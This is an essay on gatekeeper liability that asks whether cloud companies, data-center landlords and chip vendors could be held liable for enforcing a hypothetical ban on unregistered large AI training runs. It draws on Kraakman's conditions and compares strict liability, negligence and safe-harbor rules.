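# Gatekeeper Liability for Cloud Providers and Chip Vendors under AI Agreements

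## Cloud providers, chip vendors and AI agreements

Gatekeeper liability is the legal liability of a third party for failing to prevent or report someone else's violation. The gatekeeper supplies something the violator needs and can stop the violation by withholding it, as a bank can by refusing an account or an auditor by refusing to certify the books. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman gave the theory its standard form in the 1980s. It is relevant to AI because training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips, which few companies design or own in large numbers. An AI agreement between states would limit or set conditions on AI development, and each state would carry it out through its own law. States could use those laws to give part of the enforcement to the firms that sell the chips or rent them out.

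A company with forty employees and plenty of investors' money could rent 10,000 recent AI chips for four months and train a model that an AI agreement forbids, without owning any chips or a building. By the time an inspector heard of the model, the company would have spent its money on rent, and the finished model would fit on a hard drive. Several other firms would have helped supply the chips, and any of them might in principle have stopped the training, but they differ a good deal in what they could have known and done.

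### From the chip designer to the developer

The chain begins with a chip designer. Nvidia is the largest, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips. Nvidia sells chips and systems built around them. It knows which companies it invoices, but they are not always the ones that will use the chips. Fortune (2025) noted from Nvidia's securities filing that its two biggest unnamed buyers were "direct customers", which may not be the final users. One direct customer, which Nvidia did not name, accounted for 16% of its revenue in the quarter to July 2026 (EconoTimes, *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales*, 2026). So a designer could sell all 10,000 chips in the example without hearing of the forty-person company. It also has little control over a chip after the sale, since today's chips generally keep working without their maker's consent. The designer can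 refuse the next order or withhold support and software updates, but this would hardly interrupt a four-month training run.

Most chip designers don't own a factory. They send their designs to a foundry, which for AI chips is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes how TSMC in turn depends on three makers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and on a single Dutch company, ASML, for its most complex machines. A foundry sees its client's designs and order volumes, but not normally who buys the finished chips. It can withhold only the chips it has not yet delivered, which gives it real power over a designer but none over a company that rents chips already installed in a data center. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory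 and advanced chip packaging by value in 2025, and a designer shut out of those supplies would have trouble finding others.

Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the chips into servers and racks, which they sell to cloud companies, ordinary businesses and resellers. A server maker has a delivery address, and because it often installs and repairs the machines, it may also learn where they are and who runs them, unless they were sold through a reseller. After delivery, it can withhold spare parts, repairs and firmware updates. This gives it more leverage than the foundry has, but withholding them takes time to have an effect.

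The servers then go into a data center. Some data-center operators own the chips inside, while others are landlords who lease floor space, electricity and cooling to tenants with their own machines. A landlord knows the name on the lease and the size of the electricity bill. A single AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the total draw of a data center at roughly twice that of its chips, so the 10,000 chips in the example would draw about 20 megawatts. A landlord would notice a tenant of that size, but could not tell from the bill whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Cutting the power may also cut off every other customer using the same machines.

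The cloud company deals with the developer directly. It rents out compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, and the chips never leave its control. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) examines what such a company can see. The company already holds its customers' billing details and has access to basic technical data on how they use the hardware. According to the paper, it could probably use this information to work out whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how many operations the job has used. It cannot tell what data went into the training, or whether the customer carried out a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. The paper leaves open the important technical problem of how to classify jobs reliably when customers try to disguise them.

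Unlike a chip vendor, a cloud company can act on what it sees, for example by ending a customer's access in the middle of a training run. Heim and colleagues therefore give compute providers four possible roles: securing models against theft, keeping records of who used how much compute, verifying what customers do, and in some cases enforcing the rules by restricting access. They consider this more precise than export controls on chips, because a provider can adjust or withdraw a service, while a seller cannot take back a chip. The term "compute provider" covers cloud companies of every size and data-center operators that control the chips in their buildings, but not landlords who control only the electricity.

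The AI developer is at the end of the chain. It trains models and sells access to them or to products built on them. In the example, the developer is the violator and has no relationship with any firm above the cloud company. The largest developers, however, often have ties to those firms or do the same work themselves. Google designs chips, runs a cloud and trains its own models, and Epoch AI found that it held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025. Developers can also use data centers owned by rivals. Epoch AI's list of record-setting data centers gives SpaceXAI, itself a developer, as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as the user. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a firm's internal use of its own chips, so that a company could not avoid them by saying it is not a customer.

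### How concentrated the gatekeepers are

Gatekeeper liability is easier to administer when there are few gatekeepers. Epoch AI's estimates are the best figures on AI chips. For cloud services, *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports data from Synergy Research Group, a market analyst.

| What is counted | Leading firms | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing capacity, by chip designer | Nvidia | over 66% | end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
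| AI chips sold, by number | Nvidia | about half | to end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| AI computing capacity, by owner | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% | end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Spending on cloud infrastructure of all kinds | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 61% | third quarter of 2026 | Haranas |

The chip figures are uncertain because chip companies do not consistently publish their sales, and most of the intervals in Epoch AI's sales data span about a factor of two. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of AI computing power a little lower, at about three-fifths. The cloud figure includes ordinary storage and web hosting, so it is a poor guide to who rents out AI chips. Still, the industry appears to have fewer gatekeepers than finance does. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) reports that the three largest US commercial banks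 hold 35% of their market by assets.

An enforcement scheme that covered only the five largest owners of AI compute would leave out a great deal of hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI compute in May 2026 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that serves as the common yardstick.) If the five largest owners still held 71% of that, other owners had nearly six million H100-equivalents. The 10,000 chips in the example come to about 23,000 H100-equivalents, assuming each is 2.3 times as fast as an H100, the ratio Epoch AI gives for a recent Google chip. The owners outside the top five could then host about 250 such runs at once, though many of them would presumably never rent to a stranger.

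Nvidia's recent sales suggest that this remainder is growing. The five largest owners raised their share from 63% to 71% between early 2024 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But Nvidia's data-center revenue from buyers other than hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies), a category it calls "AI clouds, industrial and enterprise", rose from $16.1 billion in the quarter ending October 2025 to $40.3 billion in the quarter ending July 2026, or from 31% of the total to 45%. Nvidia's sales are an imperfect measure of who owns AI chips, since Google and Amazon also use chips of their own design. Even so, smaller AI clouds and corporate buyers are clearly acquiring chips very fast. Nvidia's total data-center revenue rose again in the following quarter, to $107.6 billion.

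A provider also has to distinguish a forbidden run from many lawful ones. The same Epoch AI analysis found that frontier AI companies do not use most of the world's AI compute.

### How a treaty duty reaches a firm

A treaty binds the states that join it but does not ordinarily bind a cloud company, so each state has to write the duty into its own law and assign an agency to enforce it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each member state to prohibit people and companies under its jurisdiction from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do, and to back this with criminal penalties. The United States passed its implementing act in 1998. The rules against money laundering rely on a looser arrangement. Governments agree on common standards through an intergovernmental body, the Financial Action Task Force, and then write national laws that require banks to verify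 identities and keep records. Heim and colleagues cite those standards as a precedent for using compute providers in a similar way.

The enforcer needs power over the firm, which usually means being in the same country. A French regulator cannot search a server hall in Virginia and will struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in France. In the example, the developer might be incorporated in one state and the cloud company in a second, with the chips in a third. The second and third states matter most for gatekeeper liability because either may be the host state, meaning the state whose law governs the compute provider or the data center it runs. If the host state has not joined the agreement, or has joined but does not enforce it, the provider has at best a duty that no one enforces. Heim and colleagues expect AI work to move to places with looser oversight unless many states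 adopt the same scheme, though they leave the international legal questions to others.

Because the industry is concentrated, a few governments hold most of this power. The three largest cloud companies are American, as are four of the five chip designers that Epoch AI tracks (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD). The fifth, Huawei, is Chinese, and its output is far smaller. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia. But Huawei builds its chips through a separate manufacturing chain, so pressure on TSMC would not affect it. An agreement would also need a special arrangement for Taiwan, which hosts most of TSMC's plants but is not a member of the United Nations and could not easily sign as a state.

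As of December 2026, no international agreement that limits AI development appears to be in force. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit training. The case for gatekeeper liability therefore rests on proposals, some of them written as draft treaties, and on existing regimes that resemble part of what an agreement would require.

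Export controls are the nearest of these. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. As Epoch AI recounts, it tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and partly loosened them later that year. Another US rule, from November 2026, covers remote access to chips. Export controls are useful evidence here because they place legal duties on private sellers and penalize them for forbidden sales. Even so, Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The parallel is limited because one group of states imposes export controls on another that never consented to them, while the parties to an AI agreement would at least have promised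 to police their own firms.

### A ban on unregistered training runs

Suppose a group of states agrees to ban any training run of more than 10^26 operations (additions or multiplications) unless the developer has first registered it with a national authority. Each state also agrees to require its own compute providers and chip vendors (the companies that design or sell AI chips, or servers that contain them) to help enforce the ban. The agreement does not specify how much care a provider must take, or what it must pay if a customer deceives it.

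President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10^26 as a threshold for reporting to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since January 2026, uses the same number.

How long a run of this size takes depends on the chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on paper, at a precision common in training. Developers seldom get much more than 40% of that in practice, so 4 × 10^14 is a fair working figure. With N such chips, and 86,400 seconds in a day,

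days needed = 10^26 / (N × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400).

By this calculation, the forty-person company's 23,000 H100-equivalents would reach the threshold in about 126 days, roughly the four months of its rental. A cloud company would have that long to notice a single customer running thousands of chips without a break. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, one of the largest data centers, would reach the threshold in about four days with the roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents Epoch AI estimates it has. The largest training run known to Epoch AI by mid-2026, for Grok 4, had used about five times the threshold. The ban would therefore cover the leading developers' biggest runs as well as the small company's. On the largest sites, a forbidden run could start and finish between a provider's monthly reviews of customer usage.

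## When it makes sense to hold a third party liable

In the example of the forty-person company, the cloud company did not train the forbidden model, and the landlord and the chip designer had even less to do with it. A state needs a reason to punish any of them. Kraakman gave the usual reason in two articles on American business law, written long before companies rented out AI chips on a large scale.

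*Corporate Liability Strategies and the Costs of Legal Controls* (1984) is about companies too poor to pay for the harm they cause. Fines do little to deter such companies, but the law can also penalize the people around them. Kraakman's survey *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998) revisits the argument. Well-funded companies nearly always insure their managers or promise to cover their losses, so a manager's personal liability matters mainly when the company has no money. The law sometimes forbids companies to cover their managers, or extends the liability to outside directors and accountants. These people then have their own money at stake and a motive to refuse to go along with wrongdoing. Kraakman called this a gatekeeper strategy.

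*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) extended the idea to anyone who does business with a wrongdoer and can disrupt the misconduct by refusing to cooperate. Its examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire immigrants without the right to work.

### Whistleblowers, accomplices, employers and enforcer-firms

A gatekeeper can withhold something a violator needs, whereas a whistleblower can only report the violation to the authorities. Many laws require third parties to both withhold and report. Huang's University of Chicago dissertation distinguishes gatekeepers who must block wrongdoers, such as auditors, from those who must report them, such as banks. An AI agreement could lead a state to require a cloud company to block violators, report them, or both.

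An accomplice knows about wrongdoing and helps with it. According to *Civil Liability for Aiding and Abetting*, when a fraudulent company goes bankrupt, its former auditor, investment bank and lawyers can expect to be sued as accomplices. A cloud company that knew about a forbidden training run and kept renting out the chips might be an accomplice under ordinary law. Gatekeeper liability can also cover a company that didn't know about the run because it didn't check.

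An employer is liable for what its staff do within the scope of their jobs, however careful it was, because it has the right to direct their work. Kraakman's survey compares the employer's threat to fire someone with the gatekeeper's power to withhold a service. But a cloud company does not direct its customers' work, so the law on employers would not normally make it liable for what they do.

Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, describes a newer arrangement in which US agencies require some of the country's largest companies, or "enforcer-firms", to police the businesses they deal with. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has ordered American Express to monitor debt collectors and call centers for deceptive practices, and the Food and Drug Administration expects Pfizer to ensure that its suppliers follow health and safety rules. These companies write inspection rights into their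 contracts and pressure or drop partners that break the law.

The Federal Trade Commission first applied the older model to Facebook, ordering it to hire an outside auditor to certify its privacy practices. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign, and Facebook could respond by hiring someone else. When Facebook itself has to monitor app developers, it has the bargaining power, because a developer that loses access to Facebook may have no business left.

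Compute providers fall between auditors and platforms like Facebook. A developer pays its cloud company, as a client pays its auditor, and can switch to another provider. But for a small developer with few other sources of chips, losing a cloud account could be as damaging as losing access to Facebook is for an app developer. A leading developer that rents whole data centers is in a much stronger position, closer to that of a large audit client.

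### Bouncers and chaperones

Kraakman also distinguished gatekeepers by how long they deal with the wrongdoer. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, explains that Kraakman's "bouncer" refuses to deal with people who look bad on some simple measure. A "chaperone" has a close and continuing relationship with a client, so it can follow and influence what the client does. Accountants and lawyers are often chaperones because they come to know their clients' businesses.

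A chip vendor's role is nearly always limited to screening customers before a sale, since most of its power ends at delivery. A landlord can screen tenants when it signs a lease. A cloud company can both screen customers and monitor them afterward. Under the ban on unregistered training runs, it could check at sign-up whether the customer had registered, then count the operations the customer used. The count matters because a forty-person company might truthfully sign up to run an existing model, then decide in the second month to train a new one, which the sign-up check would miss.

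### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman did not think that every third party who could stop a wrong should be liable for it. Zittrain quotes the four conditions he set in 1986:

1. There is "serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter".
2. The private incentives for gatekeeping are "missing or inadequate".
3. The gatekeepers "can and will prevent misconduct reliably", whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
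4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeepers "to detect misconduct at reasonable cost".

He also counted the costs to innocent third parties, such as lawful customers whom a nervous gatekeeper turns away.

*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) calls gatekeeper liability difficult, if not impossible, to justify to policy makers who are wary of new liability, because it only supplements the penalties on the wrongdoing company and its staff. Its supporters must therefore show that the combination deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives. For an AI agreement, the obvious alternative is to punish the developer but not its suppliers.

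### When penalties on the developer are not enough

Suppose a developer expects a net profit of G if nobody discovers its forbidden run, and a loss of L if the authority does, counting the money it has already spent. If p is the probability of discovery, the run stops being worthwhile when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × G, which is the same as

p > G / (G + L).

A company with few assets is hard to deter, as some invented dollar figures show. Suppose a violation would bring a profit of $500 million. At $5 per chip-hour, the forty-person company would pay about $150 million to rent 10,000 chips for 126 days. If it had another $20 million in the bank, it could lose at most $170 million, and the authority would have to discover about three runs in four to deter it. For a developer with $5 billion to lose, a 9% chance of discovery would be enough. Lawyers call a company like the first one judgment-proof,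 meaning that it has too little to pay the penalty that would deter the violation. Larger fines make no difference once they exceed what the company owns. Prison might deter the founders, but only if they live where the state can arrest them.

The condition is therefore easily met for small developers, but less clearly for the largest, which can pay very large fines. Kraakman's survey concludes that well-funded wrongdoers are generally better left to bear their own liability. However, a fine comes after the model exists and does not delete the copies. If the covered models could do more harm than any company could pay for, stopping a training run in progress is worth much more than a later penalty, even when the developer is rich.

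The misconduct also has to be serious. Failing to register a harmless training run is close to what Zittrain calls a "parking ticket"-style wrong. It becomes serious only because the state would use registration to find dangerous ones, so the case for gatekeeper liability is no stronger than the case for the registration threshold.

The case for liability also depends somewhat on the type of gatekeeper. A cloud customer rents its chips and may leave nothing for a court to seize. A landlord's tenant or a chip vendor's direct buyer often owns its machines, and a court can seize them unless a lender has a prior claim or the buyer was a shell company that has already shipped them abroad.

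The state must still find violators itself even if it makes gatekeepers liable. Huang points out that a gatekeeper with a duty to block risks punishment only if the violation is discovered. If the state raised the penalties on developers but put less effort into finding violators, a cloud company would be less likely to be punished for missing a forbidden run and would have less reason to be careful. For gatekeepers with a duty to report, Huang finds that the effect could go either way, because heavier penalties also make each report a stronger deterrent.

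### Why reputation would not do the job

In some markets, gatekeepers have a commercial reason to be strict. An investment bank that sells shares in a bad company will find it harder to sell shares in the next one, because investors remember their losses. Gerner-Beuerle (2009), in *The Market for Securities and Its Regulation Through Gatekeepers*, accepts this argument only for markets that are competitive and transparent enough for clients to tell good gatekeepers from bad ones. He doubts that the market for auditors qualifies, given that four firms audited about 80% of public companies in the United States and Europe.

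The compute market is also concentrated, but the more basic problem is that customers have little reason to avoid a careless provider. Investors avoid a careless bank because they would lose money, whereas a cloud company's other customers lose nothing when it hosts a forbidden run. Some may even prefer a provider that asks few questions. Any harm from the model would fall mostly on people who buy no compute.

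Providers also have a financial reason not to police their customers. *Reluctant Guardians* (2015) observes that accountants, lawyers and bankers exist mainly to sell services, not to detect misconduct. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024) adds that paid gatekeepers benefit from raising expectations of what they can do while going easy on clients, because this keeps revenue coming in. A $150 million contract is a small part of a hyperscaler's sales, and a hyperscaler has government contracts and a reputation to protect. For a small AI cloud with one or two buildings, the same contract might be most of a year's income. Landlords and chip vendors have little commercial reason to investigate a tenant or buyer that pays on time.

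All four kinds of firm therefore meet Kraakman's condition, which is that there is a gap in incentives for the law to fill. In Huang's summary, by contrast, a suitable gatekeeper must already have incentives. The two views can be partly reconciled, since a firm with some motive of its own needs less supervision. On that reading, the hyperscaler is the better gatekeeper, even though the law has more to add at the small AI cloud.

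### Who can actually stop a run

According to Kraakman's survey, much depends, for deliberate misconduct, on how easily wrongdoers can get around the honest gatekeepers. A hyperscaler can end a customer's access in the middle of a run, but a developer it turns away can try the many smaller providers. A single hyperscaler therefore cannot prevent the violation "reliably", though all the compute providers in the participating states might do so together. The condition thus applies to the providers as a group, and whether they meet it depends largely on how easily developers can switch between providers.

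A small AI cloud can end access just as quickly, but it might not, because it may depend heavily on the customer. Strict checks at the hyperscalers could make this worse, since violators would tend to move to the providers with the strongest reasons to accept them. Huang describes how competing gatekeepers can try to look tougher than one another so that wrongdoers go to a rival, and gives the example of banks that left Caribbean countries to reduce their exposure to money laundering.

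The landlord can stop a training run by cutting the power, and a tenant with 10,000 chips would struggle to find another 20 megawatts at short notice. This gives the landlord leverage, but cutting the power may also interrupt service to lawful customers.

A chip vendor's best chance to prevent a violation comes before the sale. If Nvidia refuses a buyer, the buyer has few other chip designers to go to, although resellers and smugglers may still offer Nvidia's chips. In the example, however, the vendor probably sold the chips to the cloud company before the developer planned its run.

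The vendor could still support the other gatekeepers. *Multiple Gatekeepers* criticizes the literature on securities fraud for overlooking that several interdependent gatekeepers usually work on the same transaction and form a web of protection. A similar arrangement might work for compute. A vendor that refused to sell new chips to a cloud company with a record of ignoring its duties would give that company a reason to monitor its customers, without having to monitor them itself.

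### Who can find out, and at what cost

The ban on unregistered runs is fairly easy to check because it depends on a count of operations. Heim and colleagues found that cloud companies probably already have the data to estimate this count. A customer with 1,000 H100-equivalents running at realistic efficiency would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 operations, so a provider could ignore most customers and concentrate on the few that rent more. This works only if developers cannot split a run among several providers without anyone noticing. A rule about training data or safety tests would fail the condition, because neither can be determined from usage records.

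A small AI cloud provider has the same technical data as a large one and fewer customers to monitor, but it may have nobody whose job is to monitor them. It is unclear whether its monitoring costs would be reasonable.

The landlord fails this condition because an electricity bill does not show what the chips are doing. According to Kraakman's survey, liability is unlikely to reduce harm when the liable party cannot monitor the wrongdoer. A duty to report very large tenants to the authority would suit the landlord better. It would cost little and would make the landlord a whistleblower, without requiring it to judge how tenants use the chips.

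A chip vendor can identify its direct buyer at moderate cost. Tracing chips through a reseller to the final user costs much more, and even a vendor that knew where every chip was would not know what software the chips were running.

Easy detection is not enough, because a badly designed rule can make a gatekeeper prefer not to look. Zittrain describes two early American cases about online services. In 1991 a court found CompuServe not liable for an allegedly defamatory newsletter in its library, since it had no reason to know what the newsletter contained. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy as a publisher, which carries heavier liability, over a message about an investment bank. The court held it against Prodigy that it had promoted itself as a family service and screened out objectionable posts. The judge acknowledged that Prodigy might respond by becoming more passive. Congress overrode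 the decision the next year.

Kraakman's survey describes the same problem for employers. A company that monitors its staff prevents some misconduct but also produces evidence that others can use against it, so it may decide that not monitoring is safer. A cloud company might likewise stop keeping detailed usage records if they were the main way to prove that it knew about a run. Whatever level of strictness is chosen, the liability rule must not leave a provider worse off for monitoring.

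Third-party liability also harms lawful customers. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, argued in *Shielding the Messengers* (2012) that the threat of liability makes online services less willing to host their users' material. A cloud company has a similar reason to refuse a university or start-up whose usage looks odd, since it loses one contract by refusing but might face a large penalty by accepting.

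| | Penalties on the violator fall short | Private incentives are weak | Can stop the violation reliably | Can detect it at reasonable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | Passes for small developers, uncertain for large ones | Passes | Uncertain: the customer may switch | Passes for counting operations, fails for what the training contains |
| Small AI cloud | Passes for small developers, uncertain for large ones | Passes most clearly | Uncertain: it may need the customer | Uncertain: it may lack staff |
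| Landlord data center | Uncertain: the tenant often owns its chips | Passes | Uncertain: it can cut the power, but crudely | Fails |
| Chip vendor | Uncertain: direct buyers own their chips, shell companies vanish | Passes | Passes before the sale, fails after it | Passes for direct buyers, fails for later users |

### Private firms as police

A cloud company that cuts off a suspected violator does something close to what a court or an agency would do, but the customer may get no hearing, explanation or appeal. In his account of enforcer-firms, Van Loo acknowledges that their work lacks transparency, that the public has no chance to comment on their rules as it does on an agency's, and that judges are unlikely to overturn what they do.

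The agencies that supervise these firms can also be much smaller than the firms' own compliance departments. In her 2020 Jotwell review of Van Loo's article, Kristin Hickman notes that by his figures Goldman Sachs has twice as many compliance staff as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has employees, and that Facebook's reviewers far outnumber the Federal Trade Commission's staff. She adds that there is little evidence on whether enforcer-firms work well, and that some may shirk or just tick boxes.

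A government can sometimes get intermediaries to restrict users without passing a law. *Who Do You Sue* describes how online platforms change their policies to avoid regulation, which leaves the affected users with no law to challenge in court. Compute providers could do the same by quietly refusing whole categories of customers. If the three largest cloud companies all refused a start-up that had done nothing wrong, it would have trouble finding enough chips elsewhere, and some of those companies would be its competitors. *Beware of the Watchdog* raises a fairness objection, questioning why the law should target intermediaries instead of wrongdoers, and argues that gatekeeper liability can also be objectionable for its consequences.

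Van Loo argues that enforcer-firms may be easier to hold accountable than traditional gatekeepers. Many sell directly to the public and have to care what it thinks. They are also already regulated, so an agency can supervise a few firms it knows instead of a new industry of auditors. He points out that the United States relied on businesses to make its personal income tax work. *The Challenge of Holding Big Business Accountable* cites many analyses suggesting that large companies are easier to govern because they are more visible and have more to lose, and then tests this view.

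These arguments apply only partly to compute. Developers who rent thousands of chips are not the general public, and wrongly refusing a start-up is unlikely to cause much public anger. Cloud companies also lack the constant supervision that banks are under. The argument about visibility is stronger, at least for the hyperscalers, because an authority could review a handful of large companies in some depth, but it is much weaker for dozens of small AI clouds.

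A better answer is to leave the providers little to decide. Under the ban on unregistered runs, the state decides who may train a large model and keeps the register, and the provider only checks a customer's name and usage against it. The provider would still need to use judgment when a customer disguises its work, but the law could let it pause the job and require the authority to decide, with reasons and a right of appeal. The authority would have to act quickly, because even a few days' pause on one of the largest sites would be expensive for a lawful customer. The pause would not destroy the customer's work, since developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from the last one.

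## How strict the liability should be

Some providers will serve a violator even when the law leaves them little to decide, so the state must determine when they should pay for it. Strict liability makes a provider pay whenever a customer has broken the agreement, however careful the provider was. Under a negligence standard, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Under a knowledge standard, it pays only if it knew of the violation or, in many laws, had reason to know.

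### What the authority has to prove

Suppose the forty-person company has finished its forbidden run and spent its money, so the authority pursues the cloud company that rented it the chips. Under strict liability, the authority has to prove that the run passed the threshold without registration and that the cloud company hosted it. Usage records would probably settle both. In *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, Hamdani (2002) explains that economists tend to like this rule because a court needs to know only how much harm was done, while the defendant, which knows its own costs better than any court, decides how much care is worth taking.

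Under a negligence standard, the authority must also prove which checks the cloud company made and which checks a reasonable company would have made. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, think this comparison is particularly difficult for a generalist judge. They expect strict liability to bring more lawsuits and negligence to bring fewer but longer ones, since victims who believe a platform was careful have little reason to sue. This matters less for an AI agreement, where a public authority would bring only a few cases. Spier and Van Loo also note that American law reserves strict liability largely for activities that stay dangerous even when everyone is careful, such as blasting. It is debatable whether renting out 10,000 chips belongs in that group, because nearly all customers are harmless but a missed violator might do great damage.

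A knowledge standard is the hardest to enforce. The authority needs emails, internal warnings or witnesses to show what people at the cloud company knew, and a violator that hides its purpose from its provider also protects the provider from liability.

The liability standard also determines who bears the losses from a violation. Strict liability puts them on the provider, which will pass on what it can to its customers. Negligence leaves the public to bear the losses from violations that careful checks miss, and a knowledge standard adds most of the losses from violations that careful checks would have caught. Strict liability looks best on these grounds, but a provider can also avoid paying by turning customers away.

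### Refusing honest customers

A cloud company can earn $2 million by renting chips to a new customer. The chips would otherwise stand idle, so refusing costs it the full $2 million. If the customer proves to be a violator, the company owes $100 million. Let p be the probability, in the company's own estimate, that the customer is a violator. If the authority discovers every violation, serving the customer is worth on average

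2 − 100p (in millions of dollars),

which is negative once p is above 2%. The company therefore gains by refusing anyone it thinks more than 2% likely to be a violator. Of fifty customers right at that point, one is a violator and 49 are honest, so at the margin it turns away 49 honest customers for each violator. The ratio is lower among the more suspicious customers it also refuses.

Whether this is too many depends on how much the honest customers lose. Hamdani's central point is that an internet host does not capture the full value of the material it removes. In 2000, after the band Metallica sued Yale over students' use of the file-sharing service Napster, the university blocked Napster, and the students bore much of the loss. Suppose the cloud customer's project is worth $10 million to the customer on top of the $2 million fee, and a violation does $100 million of harm. If everyone's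 gains and losses count, the company should accept customers whose probability of a violation is up to 12%. It will refuse everyone between 2% and 12%, because the customer bears most of the loss from a refusal.

Several changes to the rule would move the refusal point:

| Rule | Company refuses customers above | Honest customers refused per violator, at the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, $100 million fine | 2% | 49 |
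| Strict liability, $20 million fine | 10% | 9 |
| Strict liability, capped at ten times the customer's bill | 10% | 9 |
| Strict liability for 5% of the harm | 40% | 1.5 |
| Safe harbor for careful screening, applied without error | No limit, if the customer passes the screening | None beyond those who fail it |
| The same safe harbor, wrongly denied one time in ten | 20% | 4 |

A fine of about $17 million would put the refusal point at 12%, where it should be in this example. Hamdani calls this approach strict liability with scaled-down penalties, but warns that it works only for providers that lose money each time they refuse. An auction site on commission does, but a web host on a fixed monthly fee loses nothing by deleting one suspicious photograph, so even a small penalty makes it delete too many.

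A cloud company that charges by the chip-hour resembles the auction site as long as it has chips to spare. When compute is scarce, another customer is waiting, so a refusal might cost the company only $100,000 in lost time. With a $100 million fine, the refusal point would then fall to a 0.1% chance of a violation, where the company would turn away 999 honest customers for each violator. A fine that works when chips are plentiful can therefore be far too high during a shortage.

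Under a safe harbor, the law lists the checks a provider must make, and a provider that makes them and keeps the records owes nothing if a customer deceives it. This is in effect a negligence standard with the required care written down in advance. Its weakness is that courts make mistakes. If they wrongly deny the protection one time in ten, the expected fine for serving a violator is still $10 million, and the company will refuse customers with more than a 20% chance of being violators. Huang (2023) adds in *An Analysis of Precaution-Taking Behavior* that fear of such errors and of legal costs leads gatekeepers to take more care than the law requires. If courts then measure due care by what the industry does, the standard gradually rises.

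A provider protected by a safe harbor also has little reason to do more than the list requires. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* includes among the known flaws of gatekeeper liability that gatekeepers may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing. The authority would have to revise the list as violators learned how to pass the required checks.

### Strict liability with a limit

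The strongest support for strict liability comes from the debate over auditors after Enron collapsed. The law professors John Coffee and Frank Partnoy both concluded that concern for reputation had failed to keep auditors honest and that proving fault in court cost too much. Both also wanted a limit on liability, and Partnoy concedes in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (2004) that strict liability alone would be "draconian" and would make gatekeeping unprofitable.

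Coffee and Partnoy disagreed about how to limit gatekeepers' liability. Coffee proposed capping an auditor's liability at a multiple, such as ten, of the highest annual revenue it had recently received from the client. Partnoy's proposal in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001) covered gatekeepers in securities offerings, not only auditors, and removed the defense that they had investigated with due care. Each gatekeeper would instead agree to pay a percentage of what the client had to pay for the fraud, and would disclose that percentage to investors. The law would set a minimum percentage.

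Partnoy objects that Coffee's cap is unrelated to the harm. An auditor would owe the same multiple for a small fraud as for an enormous one, so it would take too much care to prevent small frauds and too little to prevent enormous ones. He also expects endless argument over what counts as revenue. On average, the two rules might cost auditors about the same. In one survey he cites, the average audit fee was $1.3 million a year. Ten times that is $13 million, while average settlements in securities class actions had recently been about $15 million to $25 million.

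For compute, the revenue multiple seems the better fit. A percentage rule needs a sum to apply to. A securities fraud lawsuit produces one, but a forbidden training run may have done no measurable harm by the time the authority finds it. The revenue multiple is based on the customer's bill, which is easy to establish, although a provider might try to spread it over several affiliates.

A fine set as a multiple of the bill also handles large contracts better than a fixed fine does. The forty-person company's contract was worth about $150 million. A provider facing a fixed fine of $100 million would still make $50 million, before its own costs, even if it were certain that the customer was a violator. If the law set the fine at ten times the bill, instead of only capping it there, the provider would refuse any customer it thought more than 10% likely to be a violator, whatever the size of the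 contract. But the fine on this contract would be $1.5 billion, which a small AI cloud could not pay, so the provider would be as judgment-proof as its customer. Coffee and Partnoy both thought of gatekeepers as insurers, and a state that chose strict liability might have to make small providers buy insurance before renting out chips on this scale.

### Charging everyone for the violators

The discussion so far assumes that the cloud company has some idea of how suspicious each customer is. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, considers what happens when clients differ in their intentions and the gatekeeper raises its price to cover its liability. The higher price may drive out only the honest clients and leave the wrongdoers.

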